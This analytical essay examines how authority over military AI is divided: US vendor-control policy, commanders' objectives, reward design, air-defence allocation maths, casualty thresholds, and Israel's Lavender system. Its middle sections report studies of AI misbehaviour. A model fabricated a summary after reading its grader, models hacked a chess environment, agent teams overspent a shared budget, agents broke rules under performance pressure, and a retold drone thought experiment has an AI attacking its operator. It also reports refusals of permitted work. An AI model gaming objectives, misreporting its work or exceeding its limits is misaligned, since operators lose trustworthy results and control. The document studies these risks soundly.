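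This rule targets a capability, so a promise not to use a kill switch is not enough. The surest way to comply is to hand over a copy of the model that the company can't reach afterwards, which the evidence in California suggests Anthropic had already done. It is less clear whether a contractual ban on a use counts as a capability to "prevent use". If it does, developers can no longer attach their own limits to military sales. If only technical means count, the two limits in the Anthropic dispute would have complied. The wording also leaves unclear whether government approval excuses everything on the list or only modifications. If it excuses only modifications, an agency couldn't let a developer keep a remote off-switch, even for a model that an enemy had stolen.

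Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. One refusal in one negotiation does not seem to be a repeated pattern. But the policies go beyond vendor control and include a ban on embedding ideological bias, so a company could lose its contracts for reasons unrelated to access.

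Three definitions affect who may set objectives, limits and autonomy. "Steerability" is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" towards given objectives. "Controllability" is the ability to follow what a system does and what results from it, and to "take corrective action". Neither definition specifies who has the ability. A developer that trains a model can shape its internal behaviour far more than any commander can, so a system could be highly steerable without the military being able to steer it. The definition of controllability also sets no time limit, so corrective action taken after an interceptor has hit an airliner would arguably qualify. The third definition describes the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals", so a planning agent that rewrites strategic direction for lower headquarters cannot be part of it.

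In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz assess the memorandum separately for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, takes "steerable" to mean steerable to the commander's intent. That is a sensible standard, but Nguyen added the reference to the commander. Nguyen thinks the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but leaves open who decides what the system may lawfully do. That could be the laboratory, the executive, the courts or Congress, and Nguyen wants it to be Congress. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than the White House admits. Horowitz approves of the emphasis on accountable commanders but doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry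 out the memorandum.

EPIC, a US privacy group, is harsher in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). It objects that Trump rescinded a Biden memorandum whose accompanying framework prohibited some uses, required extra scrutiny of high-impact ones and set minimum risk practices. The new memorandum has no such framework. It orders officials to write a governance policy within 90 days, so the limits may return, but the agencies that use the systems will have a large part in writing them. EPIC also criticises a reference to the civil liberties of "American citizens", because constitutional protections also cover many noncitizens.

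### Decision sovereignty

Wei and Shu, who proposed the state-owned software layer for thresholds and versions, wrote in response to the Anthropic dispute. They define "decision sovereignty" as a state's authoritative control over six elements of an AI-supported decision:

- policy, or which kinds of output may inform which actions
- routing, or which model or reviewer handles each task
- version, including when to upgrade, freeze or roll back a model
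- constraint, which covers refusals, use limits and the thresholds for sending a case upwards
- audit, meaning the logs and records that let someone reconstruct a decision
- action, or final approval, above all where force is involved

A state can lack control of a military AI system even when a soldier approves every strike, if a supplier's choices determine which options the soldier sees. Wei and Shu list five ways that suppliers gain such influence without meaning any harm. Suppliers write limits into models or terms, change models, can withdraw service, and hold information that the customer needs to explain an output. Officers also get into the habit of wanting whatever the leading product does well.

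By this measure, the Pentagon already had more control over Claude than its officials implied. It tested replacements before approving them, so it controlled which version it used, and Anthropic couldn't see the prompts. But the Pentagon didn't fully control the constraints. Wei and Shu's layer would only partly solve that, because software around a model can block an answer but can't make the model give one it refuses to give. They propose making models replaceable, and suggest buyers check whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification. Each replacement would also require new thresholds, because a new model makes different errors.

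The proposal is also hard to check because it is a public outline of a proprietary design, the Energetic Paradigm, whose mechanisms Wei and Shu withhold as trade secrets. A larger gap is that "the state" can mean many different people. Decision sovereignty would exist whether a minister, a programme office or a contractor's engineer edited the state-owned layer.

### Who answers for the harm

Suppose a brigade commander approves a strike on a vehicle that software has flagged as hostile, and the vehicle turns out to be a farm lorry with a family in it. The programme office had required the software to find 80% of hostile vehicles. The contractor had chosen a version that confuses lorries with launchers over one that confuses buses with launchers. The commander decided to attack but had no say in the 80% requirement or the choice of version.

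Wei and Shu point out that the state remains legally accountable for military action. This establishes which government must answer, but not which official should have acted differently. NSPM-11 makes commanders "responsible and accountable", which Horowitz reads as covering the appropriate use of AI generally, but the sentence containing that phrase concerns censorship, bias, surveillance and civil liberties. The memorandum's introduction refers more broadly to an unbroken chain of accountability, but the memorandum gives little guidance on the lorry.

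Holding the commander solely responsible is simple, and the commander was the last person who could have said no. It is fair if the commander knew how often the software made this mistake and had time to look again. If nobody passed on the error rate, the blame belongs with people earlier in the process. A better rule would hold each person responsible for what they set and for what they told the next person about it. The programme office would then answer for the 80%, the contractor for keeping quiet about lorries, and the commander for using the software in farming country.

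American law already treats manufacturers somewhat like this. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from claims over a design if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned of dangers it knew about and the government didn't. A developer that warns the Pentagon against using its model in autonomous weapons has partly met the last condition, and a department that insists on that use anyway has taken responsibility for the decision. The first condition is harder to meet, because nobody writes precise specifications for how a general-purpose language model will behave.

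None of these rules work without records. Wei and Shu want staff to be able to see which model, version, data and rules produced an output. An inquiry would also need to know who chose them.

### A command that buys its own weapons

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would give one officer authority over several rows of the table. That officer would both buy weapons, as the services do now, and use them. Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities" and promised to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Operators would work with engineers and entrepreneurs in short cycles, and decisions and money would move closer to front-line units. The obvious precedent is US Special Operations Command, which buys some of its own equipment.

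A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, report directly to Hegseth. Their memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent, sets deadlines of 31 December for consulting Congress on the acquisition and service-like authorities and 7 January for nominating a four-star commander. The command should reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027.

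Merging the two lines of authority would close part of the gap in the lorry case. A commander who had written the requirement couldn't claim not to know about it, and could correct a bad threshold in weeks instead of waiting for another organisation to reopen a contract. But the merger would also remove a check, because an officer who urgently needs drones for next month's operation has a strong reason to accept a high rate of wrong flags, and nobody outside the command would necessarily see that rate. Testers who reported to someone outside the command could restore the check.

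A new combatant command needs a statute, so Congress could attach conditions of this kind. But West and Strasiser note in their memo that if Congress doesn't pass one, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth can delegate only powers he already holds as secretary, and a successor could take them back with another memo.

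## Writing the objective

Whoever has the authority to set a system's objective must write it in a form that software can act on. Commanders are used to writing for people, and they can keep a commander's intent short because a competent lieutenant fills in whatever it leaves out. An optimiser can't do this, and each step in turning the purpose into a formula loses part of the purpose.

### From purpose to points

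Military staffs have long done this translation by hand. A student guide to targeting from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff describes a six-phase cycle that starts with the end state and the commander's objectives, moves through choosing targets and assigning forces, and ends with assessing the results. Suppose the purpose is to let the people of a shelled town go home before winter. The staff turn this into an objective, silencing the artillery around the town, and then into a measurable effect, fewer than five shells a week. A program that helps to plan the strikes might then maximise the expected number of guns destroyed. By this point the problem no longer includes the town's water supply or the possibility of a local ceasefire, which might get people home sooner than destroying guns would.

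*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes automating the early steps. Text analysis would extract the intent of the two headquarters above a unit, so a brigade's system would work from the orders of its division and corps. The same method can extract tasks that the orders state outright. Implied tasks are harder to extract because the orders don't state them. For example, seizing a hill may require securing a road first, and commanders work that out by judgment.

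The last step, from task to number, rarely appears in public. Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, printed it in full for a planning tool under development at the US Army Cyber Institute. The tool uses reinforcement learning to train a simulated squad for an "attack to destroy", which means making an enemy force ineffective. The squad earns these rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Enemy squad destroyed (ends the episode) | +5 |
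| Own squad destroyed (ends the episode) | −5 |
| One enemy soldier killed | +0.45 |
| One of its own soldiers killed | −0.50 |
| Decision that brings it closer to the enemy | +0.002 |
| Decision that takes it farther away | −0.0008 |
| Collision with an obstacle | −0.002 |

The table assigns a slightly higher value to one of the squad's own soldiers than to an enemy soldier. It has no entry for an enemy squad that surrenders or runs away, although such a squad would also be ineffective. It also has no entry for villagers, although the training ground is a mock-up of a large village.

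Corbett trained the squad in five ways. The three that scored highest, with averages of 7.75, 8.20 and 8.66 per episode, killed nobody and lost nobody. The only one that killed any enemies averaged 2.04, so anyone choosing among the five by score would have picked a squad that never attacked. Corbett attributes this to training that settled early on a locally good path and never found the better ones. Training also shrank the value of a reward by 1% for each step of delay, so a victory a thousand steps away counted for almost nothing. The reward table may also have contributed. Killing all ten enemies without loss earns 5 + 10 × 0.45 = 9.5 points, plus any points earned on the way. An episode can last 5,000 steps, so a squad that makes one decision per step and moves closer each time can earn 10 points without firing a shot.

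### Three interceptors, two missiles

Air defence has a tidier objective, known as the weapon-target assignment problem:

$$\min_{x} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i \prod_{j=1}^{M} (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} x_{ij} = 1 \;\text{ for every } j.$$

There are $N$ incoming threats and $M$ interceptors. $V_i$ is the value of whatever threat $i$ will hit, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that interceptor $j$ destroys threat $i$. The program chooses $x_{ij}$, which is 1 if interceptor $j$ goes to threat $i$ and 0 otherwise. An interceptor that goes elsewhere contributes a factor of 1, so the product is the probability that threat $i$ survives every shot at it. Multiplying this probability by $V_i$ and summing over all threats gives the expected loss. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (2026) uses the same formula from the attacker's side,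 where $V$ is the value of the enemy's targets.

Suppose a battery has three interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of a kill. One missile is heading for an air base worth $B$ and another for a town worth $T$.

| Interceptors for base / town | Chance the base is hit | Chance the town is hit | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 0 | 0.027 | 1 | $0.027B + T$ |
| 2 / 1 | 0.09 | 0.3 | $0.09B + 0.3T$ |
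| 1 / 2 | 0.3 | 0.09 | $0.3B + 0.09T$ |
| 0 / 3 | 1 | 0.027 | $B + 0.027T$ |

If the base counts for somewhat more than the town, it gets two interceptors and the town gets one. Moving the town's only interceptor to the base would cut the danger to the base by a further 0.063 and raise the danger to the town by 0.7. The program makes that move once

$$0.063B > 0.7T, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \frac{B}{T} > \frac{0.7}{0.063} \approx 11.1.$$

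At a ratio of 11 the missile has a 30% chance of reaching the town, and at 12 it is certain to.

The tipping point also depends on the interceptors' kill probability, $p$. For three identical interceptors it is $1/(1-p)^2$, which is 100 when $p$ is 0.9 but only 4 when $p$ is 0.5. A minister who fixed the ratio at 8 would therefore defend the town if $p$ were 0.7 but abandon it if $p$ were 0.5. The formula assumes that each shot is independent. If a decoy that fools one interceptor fools them all, the second and third shots add less than the table shows.

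The constraint in the formula makes the battery fire every interceptor. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), which uses a language model to help assign interceptors, also gives each one a target, so neither rule leaves any for the next salvo. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) adds the cost of firing as a second objective and looks for plans that can't improve on one objective without getting worse on the other. Somebody then has to pick one of those plans. If the base is worth twice as much as the town, firing the third interceptor reduces the expected loss by $0.21 \times 2 = 0.42$ times the town's value, so the battery should hold that interceptor back if it would save more later.

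### Who chose the ratio?

*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* scores each target on threat level and on mission relevance, which includes how close the target is to a defended asset, and multiplies each score by a weight. An engineer who adjusts those weights until test runs look sensible also sets how much protecting a town counts relative to other goals, possibly without anyone ever writing down that ratio.

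A ranked list signed by a general doesn't set the relative values of the base and the town either. The US Air Force's *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998) describes ordinal ranking as one of the easiest ways to compare targets, but a ranking gives only their order. A list with the base above the town fits a value ratio of 2 or 12, and only the lower ratio leaves the town an interceptor.

Israel argued publicly over what Iron Dome, its defence against short-range rockets, should protect. In November 2010 Major General Gadi Eisenkot, the head of Northern Command, said that such systems were for protecting military bases, even if citizens had to "suffer discomfort during the first days of battle", as Raved reported in *Eisenkot*. Local leaders near Gaza replied that the government had promised the system to civilians and that the army had to obey the government. According to *Lessons from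 the Iron Dome* (Shapir, 2013), the military still planned to keep the first battery at a base when it arrived in early 2011. After public protests, the defence minister directed the chief of staff to protect civilians instead. The first battery went to the Beersheba area on 28 March and the second to Ashkelon a week later. Ministers thus set the relative priority of civilians and bases by deciding where to deploy the batteries.

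Shapir thinks the generals had the better operational argument. A battery covers about 100 square kilometres by its developers' estimate, so Israel would need dozens to protect its towns in a war with Lebanon. Accurate missiles strengthen the argument because an enemy that can reliably hit an air base has more reason to aim at one. But elected leaders also had to consider morale and people who already felt neglected, and generals have no special expertise in weighing those concerns against protecting air bases.

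Even with a well-chosen ratio, the objective covers only what the formula includes. Shapir observes that the main damage from the rockets was economic. In each round of fighting, about a million people had to sit in shelters and schools closed, and this would have happened however many rockets Iron Dome shot down. A program that minimises expected hits leaves out the benefit of reducing this disruption, for example by reopening schools.

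### Proxy objectives

Expected hits are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the commander wants. Other obvious proxies for military software have flaws. A headquarters can raise its count of targets struck by picking easy targets, and it can shorten the time from detection to strike by skipping a check. Predicted enemy losses seem closer to what the commander wants, but a program that searches thousands of plans for the highest prediction will tend to find plans for which the prediction is too high.

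Ukraine gives its human drone crews an explicit proxy objective. Units earn "e-points" for confirmed strikes and receive equipment in return, and Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that the more targets a unit destroys, the more points it gets. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister behind the scheme, said in the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* that "when we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes." Euromaidan Press, relaying a *Politico* report, wrote that Fedorov said raising the reward for killing an infantryman from two points to six had doubled the number of "destroyed enemies" in a month.

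One month's total isn't enough to tell whether pilots killed more Russians, filmed their strikes better, or simply faced more attackers. But if Fedorov is right about the cause, a minister redirected a large part of a drone force by changing the points awarded for targets, and those pilots presumably gave other targets less attention. The ministry has since added points for reconnaissance, snipers, mobile fire groups and army aviation, which suggests that counting drone strikes had left out a lot of work the army wanted.

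### Gaming the specification

Specification gaming occurs when a system satisfies the letter of its objective but defeats its purpose. The most famous military example is a thought experiment from outside the military, which Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described as a simulation at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in 2023. In his account, a drone "killed" its operator for interfering with its mission and, after being trained not to do that, destroyed the communication tower the operator used. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* recounts that on 2 June the society added a notice to its website in which Hamilton admitted he had misspoken. PolitiFact adds that an Air Force spokesperson denied that the service had run any such simulation. Nobody has observed the behaviour, which would be a textbook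 case of specification gaming, but Hamilton still called the outcome plausible.

The evidence comes from civilian tasks. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users didn't want. In one, a sales agent is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by logging an invalid sale. In another, an agent has to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. In that setting, Claude Sonnet 3.7 opened the scoring script, found that it checked only the format of the answers, and invented a summary of an article that didn't exist. A model might do the same with an empty sensor report at a headquarters that wants every overnight report summarised by six.

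Every frontier model the researchers tested gamed its objective at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so the most and the two Claude models the least. The researchers also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Gaming rose by 32% to 170%, and far more on coding tasks than elsewhere. Telling a model not to use the particular exploit cut gaming almost to zero in the sales setting but only slightly on the coding tasks. Unlike the researchers, a commander usually wouldn't know which exploit to forbid.

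How often models game their objectives varies widely with the task. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) collects earlier results, including one from the evaluator METR, which found gaming in 0.7% of runs on general tasks and over 30% on research engineering. Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 hacked its chess environment in 88% of runs against a stronger opponent. Another benchmark of 13 models found a rate of 0% for the newest Claude models. But *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which planted loopholes in 21 text games, found that a model's behaviour in one setting didn't predict its behaviour in another. A military buyer therefore shouldn't infer much about a targeting agent from a supplier's 0% rate on a coding test.

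A team of agents can break a limit even when no single agent does. *EAIR* (2026) gave teams built on ten different models a shared compensation budget of $40 a quarter and let agents approve payments of up to $20 themselves. The teams overspent in 48 of 60 episodes, and in 47 of those the excess came from individually permitted payments by several agents. Teams overspent this way in 70.0% of episodes under mild pressure to hit performance targets and 86.7% under strong pressure, though with 30 episodes at each level the difference could be chance. The extra spending did not improve success on the service target, which stayed at 7.3%. If the shared budget were a battalion's artillery shells, the battalion could run out even though each agent kept to its own allowance.

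Li (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, built 40 scenarios in which agents try to meet performance targets. In some, the agent is directly ordered to reach a result, and in others it is only under pressure to. In a substantial number of cases, models that had broken a rule later judged their own conduct unethical. So a model that can recognise a bad plan in review won't necessarily avoid it when carrying out a task.

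### When instructions conflict

A reward table sets the objective in one place, but a language-model agent gets its objective from the developer's training, the integrator's system prompt, the operator's orders and sometimes instructions in the documents it retrieves. Training can override the system prompt and the operator's orders, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found when Claude refused some of its prompts. To resolve conflicts among the other sources, developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks retrieved text.

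This hierarchy fits a chain of command badly. A contractor's engineer may write the system prompt, while the general and the lieutenant are both users. Under the usual ranking, the engineer's instructions take priority over the general's, and the general's and lieutenant's count equally. An armed force could write its own system prompts and tag each order with the sender's rank, but the model would have to prioritize orders according to those tags.

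Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested something close to this. They gave 14 open-weight models instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as different capitalisation styles for the same field name, and scored nearly 1.9 million replies. When they numbered the instructions by priority and stated that the lower number wins, no model obeyed the ranking in 95% of its usable replies, even with only two levels. Without priority numbers, the models followed the first of two conflicting lines 72% to 95% of the time when both were in one message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. An officer who pastes two conflicting paragraphs into one order might therefore accidentally determine which one the model follows.

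By a keyword count, at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions flagged or hedged the conflict. A human staff officer given two incompatible orders would normally contact someone about them. The tests used open models with up to 122 billion parameters and conflicts over such things as file locations, so the rates may not apply to a frontier model handling a fire order.

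Stronger models can do better, but results vary widely. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations and found that compliance with the higher-ranked instruction ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Average compliance was 84.6% when a user contradicted the system prompt, but only 69.6% when retrieved text contradicted the user. The second figure should worry intelligence staffs more, because an enemy can write the text that their agents retrieve. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that some of its eight models favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and some showed no preference between the two. A buyer therefore can't assume that a new model will rank instructions the same way as the old one.

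### Giving machines intent

Hepworth and colleagues want to extend mission command to machines. Designers would shape a machine's choices with constraints and preferences that reflect the law, ethics and doctrine a commander works under. In their fictional example, an uncrewed vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander ranks concealment above speed and orders the vehicle to send a notice and a recommendation if a detour adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The message fails to get through, but the vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it afterwards.

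Hepworth and colleagues count this as disciplined initiative, meaning independent action within the commander's intent. However, the order covered notifying the commander but not what to do if the notice failed, so driving on and waiting for an answer both fit its wording. A human driver would choose from training and some knowledge of the commander. The vehicle's choice at the tree would depend on how its designers had weighed delay, exposure and obedience, probably months earlier, and not on the 5% the commander set.

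*Constraints-of-Thought* (2025) has a language model set the weights. In a board game similar to Risk, a player describes a strategy in ordinary English, such as taking the red region first as a base for defence. The model turns the description into limits, which rule out some deployments, and weights, which rank the rest. This is convenient for a commander who can't write a formula, but the model then sets the ratio between the base and the town.

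Nichols (2026) argues in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that agents can receive intent as subordinates do, provided that human commanders own every authority and risk. Nichols has tried this with dozens of agents that search for underpriced computer hardware. The experience is useful, but the stakes are much lower than in military command, since an agent that misreads intent there loses the price of a graphics card.

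Others doubt that anyone can model war well enough for such delegation to work. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, cite research showing that few tactical or operational models that aren't based on physics have ever been adequately validated. Even with physical laws and vast amounts of data, weather forecasters can see only about a week ahead. Predicting an enemy's next move is more like playing rock, paper, scissors, where more data may show how often an opponent plays rock but won't reveal the next throw. Opponents also adapt to whatever a system does well. Shapir reports that groups in Gaza changed how they fired rockets after Iron Dome appeared, apparently to overwhelm it with crowded salvos.

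These doubts apply to some tools much more than others. Probasco and colleagues accept predictions that rest on physics, such as where a ballistic missile will land, and test firings can supply a kill probability. Corbett's simulated soldiers can't take cover in a building or call for artillery, so a plan that wins in the simulator may fail in a real village. Preferences are a separate difficulty because a commander can't check directly whether the intent of an order got across. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet defined or measured a machine's understanding of an order.

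The same story includes a partial remedy. Before it leaves, the vehicle gives a back brief, in which a subordinate repeats the mission and its main limits to the commander. Repeating the words proves little, but staff could ask the system to make decisions instead. If they gave an air-defence program three interceptors against two incoming missiles in an exercise, they would see what it does about the town.

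## Writing the constraints

If that exercise showed the program leaving the town undefended, a minister could raise the town's value in the formula, which would make this happen less often. The minister could instead add a rule that every missile heading for a town gets at least one interceptor. The rule is firmer, but no plan can satisfy it if four missiles head for towns and the battery has three interceptors. Somebody has to decide in advance what the program does in that case. Engineers can write most limits on military software in either form, and the software may behave quite differently depending on which they use.

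### From rules to software

Limits come from several sources. The law of armed conflict applies to every force and forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, among other things. Rules of engagement belong to one operation and may change from week to week. Governments add policies that go further than the law, for example to reassure an ally. Headquarters keep lists of places that their forces may not strike, and suppliers put limits into contracts, as Anthropic did. Engineers have five main ways to build such limits into a system:

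| Form | What happens when a plan reaches the limit | A rule that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard block | The program discards the plan | No strikes on listed hospitals |
| Penalty weight | The plan loses points but can still win | Avoid damaging roads |
| Required approval | The program holds the plan until a named officer decides | Casualty thresholds |
| Boundary in space or time | The weapon can't engage outside an area or after a deadline | Rules of engagement for one sector or phase |
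| Trained refusal | The model usually declines | A developer's usage policy |

Picking the wrong form changes the rule. If a plan loses 50 points for hitting a hospital, the program will still propose hitting it if the launcher next door is worth more than 50. Somebody also has to turn each contract term into one of these five forms.

Trained refusals are the least predictable of the five, because a model that usually declines will sometimes comply, and may also refuse legitimate work. However, they can cover situations nobody thought to list. For a limit that engineers can define exactly, such as a set of coordinates, a filter outside the model is better, provided tests show it works while the system is running.

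Even a hard block takes a lot of clerical work. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the categories that US no-strike lists must include, such as medical facilities, schools, dams and refugee camps. Staff give each place a distinct name, an identification number, a category code and mapped boundaries. Coordinates from coarser satellite imagery are not accurate enough for the automated tools. If a clinic moved into a warehouse last week, the software does not protect it until somebody adds it to the list, although the law protects it from the first day. Places can also lose their protection, for instance if fighters use one as an artillery position, so somebody needs the authority to remove entries. The regional combatant commander approves the list.

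### Prices and caps

Suppose a program offers three plans for the same target and scores each one as its military value minus $w$ times its expected civilian harm. The penalty weight $w$ is the amount of military value needed to offset one unit of expected harm.

| Plan | Value | Harm | Score at $w=0.25$ | Score at $w=1$ | Score at $w=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 16 | 4 | 15 | 12 | 8 |
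| C | 20 | 12 | 17 | 8 | −4 |

Plan B beats C when $16-4w > 20-12w$, which means $w > 0.5$. Plan A beats B when $10 > 16-4w$, which means $w > 1.5$. So the program picks C below 0.5, B between 0.5 and 1.5, and A above 1.5. An official who sets $w$ at 0.4 has chosen C, the most harmful plan, possibly without having seen it.

A hard cap of 5 on expected harm rules out C whatever the penalty weight $w$. This helps if nobody trusts the weight, or if somebody might inflate a target's value to get a plan through. But the cap doesn't distinguish between plans that satisfy it, so a penalty weight is still necessary for the program to favor less harm among them. If $w$ is zero, the program picks B over A, and it would pick a plan worth 10.1 with a harm of 5 over one worth 10 with no harm.

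With a cap, a small error in the harm estimate can also decide whether a plan is allowed. If an analyst revises a plan's expected harm from 5.1 to 4.9, the plan goes from forbidden to allowed, though the strike is almost unchanged. As with predicted enemy losses, a wide search tends to find plans whose harm is underestimated.

A cap on each strike doesn't limit total harm. Suppose ten targets come up in a day, each with the same three possible plans. With the cap of 5 and no penalty weight, the program picks B every time, for a total value of 160 and an expected harm of 40. Switching a target from A to B adds 6 points of value and 4 of expected harm, so under a daily harm limit of 20 the program does best by using B for five targets and A for the other five. The total value is then 130 and the expected harm is 20. Loosening the limit would add 1.5 points of value per extra unit of harm, so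 the limit implies a penalty weight of 1.5 even though nobody entered one.

Staff may come to treat daily limits as an allowance to use up. The limits also cannot replace judgment about each strike, because an attack that causes excessive harm is unlawful even if it is the only one that day.

### Rules that need judgment

Rules translate well into software when they depend on facts a sensor or database can supply. "No artillery north of the river after midnight" requires the position, the time and the weapon type. "Fire only on people who show hostile intent" is much harder to encode, because a man running towards a checkpoint may be attacking it or fleeing something behind him.

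Proportionality is even harder to write as a constraint. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which Defense Daily quotes in a history of US casualty limits, prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", but it sets no ratio between the two. The advantage also depends on the situation. Killing a sniper who has pinned down a retreating company brings a much larger advantage than killing one who guards an empty road. The value score could differ between the two snipers, but somebody would have to judge it in each case, which is the judgment the formula was meant to replace.

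Lawyers usually ask what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) recommends that Danish commanders learn enough about a system's training, testing and risks to meet this standard. A commander who sees "expected harm: 4" can't judge the plan well without knowing how often such estimates are wrong.

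Software can still do part of the legal work. Even when an attack is proportionate, commanders must take feasible measures to reduce the risk to civilians, as The Cipher Brief explains in a defence of Israeli targeting. A program can check whether another weapon or another hour would bring the same advantage with less expected harm, and reject the worse plan. Plans A, B and C all pass this check, because each increase in harm also brings more advantage. But the commander has to judge whether it is feasible to wait until evening while troops are under fire.

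### The American cut-off value

For more than a decade, the United States set numerical limits on acceptable civilian casualties. Adams (2017) defines the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV) as the highest number of possible civilian casualties per target that a given decision-maker could accept. A commander who expected more had to ask a superior for approval, so engineers who coded the NCV as a hard block would have made it stricter than the policy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also instructed commanders not to use the casualty estimation method as the sole reason to delay fire on a lawful target.

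The president or the defense secretary set the number for each operation, and combatant commanders could set their own if neither had done so. Analysts then worked through up to five levels of estimate. At the first four, they looked for a weapon, fuze or aim point that would keep nearby people and buildings outside the hazard area. If they couldn't find one, they estimated casualties by multiplying the affected floor area by the usual number of people in that type of building and by a casualty factor. The factor was either 1.0 or 0.25, depending on the building, the weapon and the fuze.

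For example, a two-storey house has 1,500 square feet on each floor, and half of the house is inside the hazard area. At an assumed 4 people per 1,000 square feet, that half holds six people, so the estimate is either 6 casualties or 1.5, depending on the casualty factor. With an NCV of 5, that factor alone would determine whether the local commander could approve the strike.

The method left out secondary explosions and people whose presence analysts couldn't predict, such as pedestrians and passing drivers, so a strike could fall within the casualty limit and still kill many more people than estimated. In March 2017 a US bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. Defense Daily reports that the general who approved the strike didn't know the civilians were inside, but accounts conflict on what the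 military knew beforehand.

The NCV began partly as a way to let commanders go ahead with strikes. Peter Gersten, who ran a Predator drone cell in 2001, told Defense Daily that a military lawyer blocked a strike on the Taliban leader Mullah Omar because four unidentified people stood nearby. US Central Command then held a conference to agree on limits in advance, so that a commander with a limit of 6 civilian casualties and an estimate of 4 could strike without an argument. The limit was 30 for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. It was zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration, until the rules loosened at the end of 2016.

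The Pentagon dropped NCVs in 2018 because, a spokesman said, it "did not find them to be either effective or useful". Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting official, thinks they served little purpose because nobody compared the predicted deaths with the actual ones. His own team had used old census figures in Iraq. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argues that a limit of zero is far stricter than the law requires and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

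Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch defends the numbers as a "forcing mechanism" because they make officials discuss what harm they would accept before a campaign starts. Chris Woods of the monitoring group Airwars says civilian harm falls when the limit is low. That is plausible, but the US loosened its rules while the fighting was moving through Mosul, where crowding would have raised the death toll under any limit. Garlasco's objection is a better reason to check the estimates than to abolish the limit, since commanders who weigh proportionality without a number rely on the same estimates.

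### Lavender and Gospel

The best-known casualty thresholds since then are Israeli. Abraham's *‘Lavender’*, published by +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, reports six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of how the army used the Lavender system after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The officers said that at its peak the system marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. The Israeli military rejected much of this in a written reply to the Guardian.

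| Subject | Testimony | Documents | The military's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring people | A rating from 1 to 100 for nearly every resident | An officer's 2023 lecture on ranking people by likeness to known militants | Lavender is a database, and no AI system identifies militants or predicts who is one |
| Errors | About 10%, from a manual check of several hundred names | None cited | Analysts independently verify that each target is lawful |
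| Time per approval | About 20 seconds, to confirm that the target was male | None cited | As above |
| Civilian deaths allowed per junior militant | 15 or 20, and 5 for a time | None cited | Officers assess each strike individually, never by category |

The documents support the first row fairly well. In the lecture, the head of the data science centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, said that "we rank the results and determine the threshold", and added that people make the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes the lecture described either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The military's denial is hard to reconcile with the lecture, unless the lecture described a different tool or the tool was no longer in use by 2024. The documents don't establish the error rate, the 20 seconds or the casualty limits.

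The testimony about the limits has outside support. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that mid-ranking officers had been authorized to risk up to 20 civilians per strike. The newspaper had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, according to GMA Network's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza assault*. The Forward noted that the army told the Times its rules of engagement had changed but its methods had remained lawful. The Jerusalem Post reported that in earlier wars with Hamas, the air force could strike only if it knew no civilians would die.

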